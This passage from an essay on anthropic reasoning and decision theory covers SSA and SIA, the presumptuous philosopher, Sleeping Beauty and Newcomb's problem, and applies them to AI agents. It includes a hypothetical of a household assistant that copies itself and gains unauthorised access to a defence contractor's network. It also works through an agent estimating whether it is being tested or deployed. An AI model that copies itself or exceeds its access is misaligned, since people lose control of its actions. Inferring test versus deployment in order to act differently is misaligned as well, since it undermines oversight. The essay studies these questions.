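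Armstrong now thinks the question of which agent is really selfish has no answer. Our ordinary idea of selfishness developed in a world without copying, where both versions fit it. They differ in cases such as a teleporter that scans you, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish person would step in happily, while a physically selfish one might not.

### The philosopher's bets

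Bostrom gives the number of observers under each theory, but a policy's consequences depend on how many people follow it. Armstrong notes that if there were exactly one presumptuous philosopher under either theory, the other observers would make no difference. Suppose instead that there is one philosopher under T1 and 10^12 identical ones under T2, in proportion to the two populations. Each can accept a bet that wins £1 if T2 is true and loses £y if T1 is true.

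If T2 is true, a trillion philosophers win the bet together, and if T1 is true, only one loses. For a total altruist, accepting is therefore worth ½ × 10^12 − ½ × y, so the philosopher should risk up to a trillion pounds to win one. A psychologically selfish philosopher knows about the other winners but doesn't care about them, so the bet is worth only ½ − ½ × y, and the philosopher should risk at most one pound to win one.

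(Armstrong's own figures are different because he misstates Bostrom's case. He gives T1 a trillion observers instead of a trillion trillion, which makes the ratio 10^24. In a later treatment, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, the odds are a trillion to one. The argument is the same with either number.)

An average altruist also stops at even odds. This is true even if the average covers all observers, because philosophers are the same fraction of them under both theories, one in 10^24.

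Armstrong thinks that the altruist's bets are no stranger than other cases of maximising expected utility with large stakes and small probabilities. They make more sense than the bets in Bostrom and Ćirković's sequel, where the philosopher seems to be wasting money, but the altruist would behave in the same way. Suppose every philosopher sees a separate run of the experiment, which misleads one time in a million, and the result favours T1. If T2 is true, a million philosophers have still seen that result, compared with one if T1 is true. The altruist should therefore keep betting on T2 at odds of up to a million to one. Anyone watching would see the philosopher lose repeatedly, as in the sequel, and would have to trust that other people's possible winnings justified the losses.

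Armstrong's verdict on the selfish philosopher conflicts with his own table. He writes that a selfish philosopher bets like SSA, but this is true only of the psychologically selfish kind. Suppose there are a trillion possible philosophers, all of whom exist on T2 and only one of whom, chosen at random, exists on T1. A physically selfish one exists for certain on T2 but has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing on T1. For that philosopher the bet is worth

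½ × 1 − ½ × 10^−12 × y

and the limit is a trillion to one again, without any altruism. Armstrong had already applied ADT to the philosopher in an earlier series of posts, which included *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, before he separated the two kinds of selfishness. The passage in the paper is probably a survival from that version.

In a related objection, a LessWrong reader told him that betting at even odds seems to assume the philosopher would exist on both theories. But if there are more philosophers in the larger universe, some of them have no counterpart in the smaller one. The reader imagined a button that no philosopher could be sure was safe to press. It does nothing if the universe is small, but if the universe is large, it kills everyone who wouldn't have existed in a small one.

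The objection is similar to Olum's laboratory example, in which SSA's figures were right only for a subject with a guaranteed place. A psychologically selfish philosopher has no such guarantee either, and arrives at even odds by caring about whoever exists if T1 is true as if that person were the philosopher.

ADT also offers a different reading of the Doomsday argument. Suppose one event would ensure humanity's survival and an unrelated event is equally likely. An average altruist must choose between two coupons, each paying £1 if one of these events happens. She prefers the coupon on the unrelated event because a pound raises average welfare less in a larger population. If each event has a probability of 1/2, and humanity will total 200 trillion people if it survives and 200 billion if it doesn't, that coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her as the survival coupon. She gives survival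 a probability of 1/2 throughout, even though she seems to be betting on doom. A total altruist would be indifferent between the coupons.

### Which theory is true?

The physicists wanted to know whether T1 or T2 is true, not how to bet. ADT explains why a total altruist and an average altruist would bet differently even when they agree about cosmology, but it provides no probability for either theory beyond the 1/2 the physicists started with.

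One LessWrong commenter defends ADT by pointing out that decisions depend on values in ordinary cases too. Suppose you guess the result of a coin toss, and you get $100 if you correctly guess heads, but two strangers get $100 each if you correctly guess tails. Your best guess depends on how much you care about the strangers, and nobody finds this puzzling. The example shows that ADT's dependence on values isn't a defect. But everyone agrees that the coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, whereas the probability in Bostrom's case is disputed.

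Dai has become less confident that the updateless approach solves the problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that treating theories of anthropic reasoning as preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and asks where the preferences come from. UDT also assumes that agents have no preferences about themselves as such, but humans seem to have them. If you haven't settled whether to add or average over copies, you can't use ADT to decide how to bet on T2. People who find the philosopher absurd might conclude that they are average altruists, but they would be choosing an ethical theory to suit their intuitions about physics.

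Armstrong once held that anthropic probabilities don't exist, and that only decisions have right answers. He withdrew this in *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), where he argues that the probabilities do exist but answer different questions. For example, there might be a long series of universes, each equally likely to be small, with one copy of you, or large, with N copies, where every copy sees its own string of random bits. The proportion of your copies that are in large universes is then N/(N + 1), the SIA answer, while the proportion of universes containing you that are large is 1/2, the SSA answer.

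You could also ask what proportion of the universes that contain someone with exactly your experiences are large. This corresponds to Radford Neal's method, and the answer changes as you watch the random bits. If N is a trillion, the odds start even, and each bit roughly doubles them in favour of a large universe until they approach a trillion to one after about forty bits. The bits carry no information about the size of the universe, so you could predict this change in advance.

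On this account, both sides in Bostrom's story can be right. If every copy of the philosopher guessed T2 in a long series of such universes, only about one guess in a trillion would be wrong, but the guesses would be wrong in half of the universes. Armstrong argues that decision theory determines which question matters for a given purpose. A total altruist needs to know where most of the copies are, while an average altruist needs to know which kind of universe is more common.

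A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that the question must have one answer, because if copying happens all the time in our universe, the frequencies we remember should settle the matter between SSA and SIA. But remembered frequencies are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a coin toss splits you into two people on tails and leaves you alone on heads, and everyone repeats the experiment many times. Most of the people at the end will remember tails about two thirds of the time. If you instead start with the original person and follow one of the two at random after each split, you will see tails about half the time. You would remember how your own tosses went, but that wouldn't determine which of these frequencies you should have expected.

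Armstrong later advised using SIA in practice, provided that there are no exact copies, no complications from decision theory and no unusual questions. He finds it more natural to count people across all universes than to average over universes, though he presents this as a personal judgement. A philosopher who follows this advice again favours T2 by a trillion to one if T2 makes it a trillion times more likely that this particular philosopher exists.

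### Agents that are not exact copies

The coupon calculations rely on the copies being identical, since only then can Beauty be sure that her other selves will choose as she does. To extend ADT to agents who merely resemble each other, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. For example, identical agents reason in the same way, so a belief that they will choose alike comes true, while a belief that they will choose differently turns out false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility assuming that it holds.

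Armstrong's example returns to the Beauty who gives her winnings to a cause. Suppose each waking self has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. Below £2/3 both kinds of Beauty want to buy, and at more than 5p above £2/3 neither does, so the waking selves can safely assume they will decide alike. Between those prices, if both relied on that assumption, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, so the assumption would be false whenever their tastes differed. Without the assumption, neither buys at these prices.

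For the same reason, altruistic and selfish philosophers are not linked. Even if they all believed they would bet alike, their different values would lead them to bet differently. An altruist should therefore count only the other altruists among the winners on T2.

ADT is incomplete for agents who differ in this way, because several self-confirming linkings may be available and each agent may prefer a different one. Armstrong leaves open how the agents should divide the gains. Agents who cooperate through such links may also do worse than agents who don't. Dai describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. When random pairs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the causal decision theorists do better, because they defect against partners who cooperate.

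## What the assumptions change for an AI agent

Sleeping Beauty needs a drug that erases memories and Incubator needs a machine that makes people, but a program can get into either situation much more easily, because anyone with the code can run it again from the same starting state. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways this can happen. Users may run the same code in many places, with no instance having the others' information. Designers may want an agent to forget private data after using it. Another agent may first run it in a simulation to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world, and the real instance won't remember the simulation. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, where a player lacks information it once had. Imperfect recall is easier to model in software than in people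 because what the agent will forget is clear.

### A test or the real thing?

Suppose developers test an agent either once or 99 times, then deploy it once. The agent gives each number of tests a prior probability of 1/2, and every run looks the same to the agent. How likely is it that the current run is the deployment?

SSA, with all the runs as the reference class, leaves the two hypotheses at even odds. One run in two is the deployment if there is one test, and one in a hundred if there are 99, so

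P(deployed) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1/100 = 25.5%

SIA first weights each hypothesis by its number of runs, which makes 99 tests fifty times as likely as one:

P(deployed) = (1/51) × ½ + (50/51) × 1/100 ≈ 2%

If the developers reveal the number of tests, both rules give a probability of 1/2 when there is one test and 1/100 when there are 99. They disagree only about whether the agent running at all is evidence that there are more tests, which is the dispute about T1 and T2 on a smaller scale.

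An updateless agent needs neither 25.5% nor 2%. Suppose that in every run it can stop and ask a human before taking a risky step. Asking prevents damage worth b in deployment and wastes time worth c in a test, and the agent cares about the total. Since all the runs follow the same policy, asking is worth

b − ½ × c − ½ × 99c = b − 50c

and the agent should ask if b is more than 50 times c. If nothing is at stake in the tests, c is zero, and it should ask however unlikely deployment is. If the tests also determine whether the developers deploy it, that effect belongs in the sum too. And as long as the runs really are indistinguishable, the agent has no way to ask in tests and skip asking in deployment.

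### How many copies are there?

The illustration assumes that we can count the runs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, some of which shut down afterwards, and together they gain unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory. Even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

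To establish whom to hold liable, Arbel and his co-authors propose legal entities, owned by humans and run by AIs, that would give courts something stable to count. An agent couldn't work out n in SIA from a register of such entities. That number includes only observers in the agent's exact situation, so it excludes copies with visibly different tasks. It is still unclear whether to count programs, runs or moments within a run.

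Whether the agent counts runs or calls can matter more than whether it uses SSA or SIA. Suppose the agent in the illustration knows that there are 99 tests, so SSA and SIA agree. Each test consists of ten calls to the model and the deployment consists of a thousand, and the agent can't tell how many calls came before. Its chance of being deployed is 1% if it counts runs, but about 50% (1,000 out of 1,990) if it counts calls. If the agent can see that it is on its third call, both counts give 1%, because every run has exactly one third call.

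### Credences and decisions come in pairs

An updateless agent can avoid most of these questions, but an agent that updates needs one rule for its credences and another for its decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it causes, while evidential decision theory also includes what the choice is evidence for, such as identical copies making the same choice. The two differ when a Beauty who cares about her total winnings is offered Armstrong's coupon, which costs £x and pays £1 on tails. On waking, she counts one purchase if she reasons causally, but if she reasons evidentially, she counts two on tails and one on heads.

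| Decision rule | Credence rule | Credence in tails | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | SIA | 2/3 | 2/3 − x | £2/3 |
| Evidential | SSA | 1/2 | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Causal | SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Evidential | SIA | 2/3 | 4/3 − 5x/3 | £4/5 |

Her best policy, as before, is to buy below £2/3. A causal reasoner with SSA turns down coupons at 60p, although buying them would earn 10p per experiment on average. An evidential reasoner with SIA makes the opposite mistake and buys at 75p. She expects to gain about 8p but loses 12.5p per experiment on average, because she counts the second waking on tails twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings.

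In the test example, too, the causal reasoner with SIA and the evidential reasoner with SSA both ask for help when b is more than 50 times c, as the updateless agent does. The causal reasoner with SSA asks once b is about three times c, and the evidential reasoner with SIA asks only once b is 97 times c. Armstrong points out that you can't work out an agent's credence rule or decision rule from its actions alone, because the first two pairings generally lead to the same choices.

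In *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano finds the same double counting in a case with no uncertainty about who you are. Suppose you give a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". You should be willing to bet on the statement at odds of up to 99 to 1. Now suppose there are many copies of you, each with a calculator. An evidential reasoner updates to 99%, then also considers that 99% of the copies will make this bet if the statement is true and only 1% if it is false. Multiplying the two 99-to-1 ratios gives odds of about 9,800 to 1, so the reasoner bets as if the probability were 99.99%.

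A policy chosen in advance comes out at 99 to 1, and it already takes into account that the number of copies who bet depends on whether the statement is true. That dependence therefore doesn't justify the longer odds. Christiano concludes that being updateless is essentially obligatory for evidential reasoners.

### What the theorems establish

The two good pairings don't always work. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that causal decision theory with SIA does maximise the expected total in what he calls additive games. In these games, such as the coupon, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and each action adds a separate amount to the payout. The proof works because SIA gives each waking a credence proportional to the probability of the coin result that produces it, which is also that waking's weight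 in the advance calculation.

The result fails without additivity, even when nobody disputes the credences. In one of Conitzer's games, Beauty is certain to wake three times, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days, pressing Right today earns her $100 more, whichever button that is. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned her $200. Conitzer then adds a coin toss so that a Beauty with plainly wrong credences earns more than one with the right ones. He takes this as a warning against judging credences by how much money they make, and doesn't think his theorem settles whether SIA is correct.

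Evidential decision theory with SSA has its own counterexample. A three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge. Beauty wakes once in a red room on heads, once in a blue room on tails, and once in each on edge. (The colours are added here.) Pressing Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 each time on edge. Always pressing Left is the best policy, worth 2 on average, against 4/3 for always pressing Right. But when Beauty wakes in the red room, she gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. If she treats pressing Right here as evidence that she would also press it in the blue room, Right seems worth ½ × 4 = 2 and Left only ½ × 3 = 3/2, so she presses Right.

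In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer turns this kind of problem into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He argues that evidential reasoners are vulnerable to it whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. A commenter on Christiano's post infers that evidential decision theory shouldn't be combined with any updating on empirical evidence.

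Tewolde and colleagues, building on a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, give a result for the two good pairings that is more general but weaker than the theorem for additive games. In any single-player game with imperfect recall, the best advance strategy is an equilibrium under both pairings, meaning that an agent already following it has no reason to depart from it. The first pairing is causal reasoning with SIA-style credences. The second is evidential reasoning with a form of SSA whose reference class contains only the situations the agent can't tell apart.

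The evidential half of this avoids the three-sided coin by assuming that if the agent changes its mind in the red room, its choice in the blue room stays the same. This is doubtful for a program that gets two prompts differing only in the date, since it will probably respond to both in the same way.

An agent may not find the best strategy even when that strategy is an equilibrium. A comment on *CDT EDT UDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2, so he should keep driving. But if his policy is always to exit, he must be at the first exit now. A causal reasoner with SIA then sees no reason to change, because driving on would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave and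 get 0.

If c is the probability of continuing at each exit, the policy is worth 1 − c + 2c². Its value peaks at 1 when c = 0 and at 2 when c = 1, so someone who starts below c = ¼ and improves the policy in small steps stops at the lower peak, c = 0. The evidential reasoner avoids this here because changing the policy changes what happens at both exits.

Tewolde and colleagues show that this is typical. The causal equilibria are exactly the points where conditions for a local optimum hold, so standard gradient methods are suitable for finding them. Finding the best strategy is much harder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that deciding whether some strategy reaches a target value or all of them fall short by a fixed margin is NP-complete. A fast method for every such game would therefore solve many other hard problems. An updateless agent has to solve the same optimisation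 problem, so giving up anthropic probabilities doesn't make its decisions easy to compute.

### An agent that prefers short programs

All of these calculations start from a prior, and Solomonoff induction supplies one. It is an idealised method of learning that no real computer can carry out in full. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the learner's observations, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. Such a program is usually taken to describe a world and then give the observer's location in it.

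This appears to undo the philosopher's argument. If T2 has 10^12 times as many observers who could be you, it also has 10^12 times as many programs that end at one of them. But singling out one observer from 10^12 times as many takes about 40 more bits, because 2^40 is roughly 10^12. Each program on T2 therefore has about a trillionth of the weight of a program on T1, so the factors cancel and the odds return to even. The effect is like Olum's penalty on larger universes, but here it comes from the extra bits needed to specify where you are.

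The cancellation needn't be exact. If a program gives each observer a number and smaller numbers take fewer bits, the total weight of n observers grows roughly as the logarithm of n. A theory with a trillion copies of you would then be about 28 times as likely as one with a single copy. With Bostrom's populations of 10^24 and 10^36, the theory with more observers would be only about 1.5 times as likely. Even these ratios may be too high, because a program also has to mark where the number ends, and once it does, the extra weight from adding observers can never exceed a fixed limit.

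A more basic objection is that the universe contains no numbered list of observers. A program might instead give the coordinates of your senses, and then its length depends on the volume of space. T2 is larger than T1, so the factors still cancel. But T3 and T4, from Bostrom and Ćirković's sequel, differ only in how densely observers fill the universe. Coordinates are equally long in both, so the philosopher's odds return in full. If a program that searches for observers and picks one from the results is shorter, the factors cancel again. Whether they cancel therefore depends on which kind of program is shortest, which nobody knows.

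*Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues that the method really agrees with SIA and gives each of the three wakings a probability of 1/3. Heads would get 1/2 if both wakings on tails took one bit more to describe than the waking on heads, where "heads" already implies Monday. But "Tuesday" already implies tails, so the Tuesday waking has an equally short description. Monday on tails does take an extra bit, but it can be described in two ways, "Monday, and tails" and "tails, and Monday", which together carry as much weight as one description that is a bit shorter. The author expects something similar to happen with T1 and T2 but admits having no proof. With 10^36 observers there are countless ways to describe each one, and no one has shown how they add up.

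Even if the odds came out well, the weights on individual observers would be hard to accept. If a million identical copies of a program run on numbered servers, then in a simple code each copy should be about half a million times more confident of being on server 1 than on server 1,000,000, because 1 takes one binary digit and 1,000,000 takes twenty. Few people would bet that way. The uneven weights have the advantage of giving sensible totals even for infinitely many copies, where SIA breaks down. But there are many programming languages, and the choice among them can change which copies are favoured. It is also only an assumption that the shortest program for your observations describes a world first and a location second.

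### When the predictor runs the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take both or only the opaque box, which contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already inside. But if the predictor works by simulating you, you may be the simulation, and then your choice determines what goes into the opaque box.

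Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that even a causal reasoner can favour taking one box. If the reasoner thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking two. This assumes that the simulation wants the real person to be paid. A simulation that is "physically selfish", in Armstrong's terms, gains nothing either way.

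If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the choice between SSA and SIA matters again. The predictor could get this accuracy by tossing a coin, then filling the opaque box at random on heads and running a simulation of you on tails. You then make the choice once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. The chance that you are the simulation is 1/4 by SSA and 1/3 by SIA. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a causal reasoner takes one box on either figure. With $400,000 in it, taking one box is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. A causal reasoner who uses SIA takes one box, because the expected gain is about $333,000 and the expected cost is about $267,000. One who uses SSA takes both, because taking one box would gain an expected $250,000 and cost $300,000.

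Cooper and colleagues extend the method to agents who merely reason alike. In one of their examples, Dorothea's twin Theodora faces the same choice twice, and each time behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and usually followed the majority. Dorothea can reach the best policy by causal reasoning only if she assigns a probability of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of six simulations, even though Theodora isn't described as running any. The 1/7 seems less like a belief about where Dorothea is than a way of encoding a goal, which is how Adlam sees such credences. The method also requires the other party's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. When it doesn't, sometimes no reasonable credences would make a causal reasoner's choice match the best policy.

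Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that uses statistical patterns in data such as people's ages or grades could be accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that you should still take both, because the predictor isn't simulating you and the contents are fixed. He thinks near-perfect prediction of a human would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If functionalism is right that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real participant. Causal decision theory would then also recommend taking one box.

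Neal's standard participants are human, and simulating them is not yet possible. To simulate a program, a predictor needs only the code and the input. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the program is conscious, because the same code with the same input and the same random numbers produces the same choice in the simulation and outside it.

Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, it may be best to choose at random. For example, suppose the predictor runs three copies of the agent, each with its own random numbers, and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. An agent that takes both boxes with a small probability q gains an average of $1,000 × q from the transparent box. It loses the million only if two or more copies take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3q². The best value of q is one in 6,000, which earns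 the agent about eight cents more on average than always taking one box.
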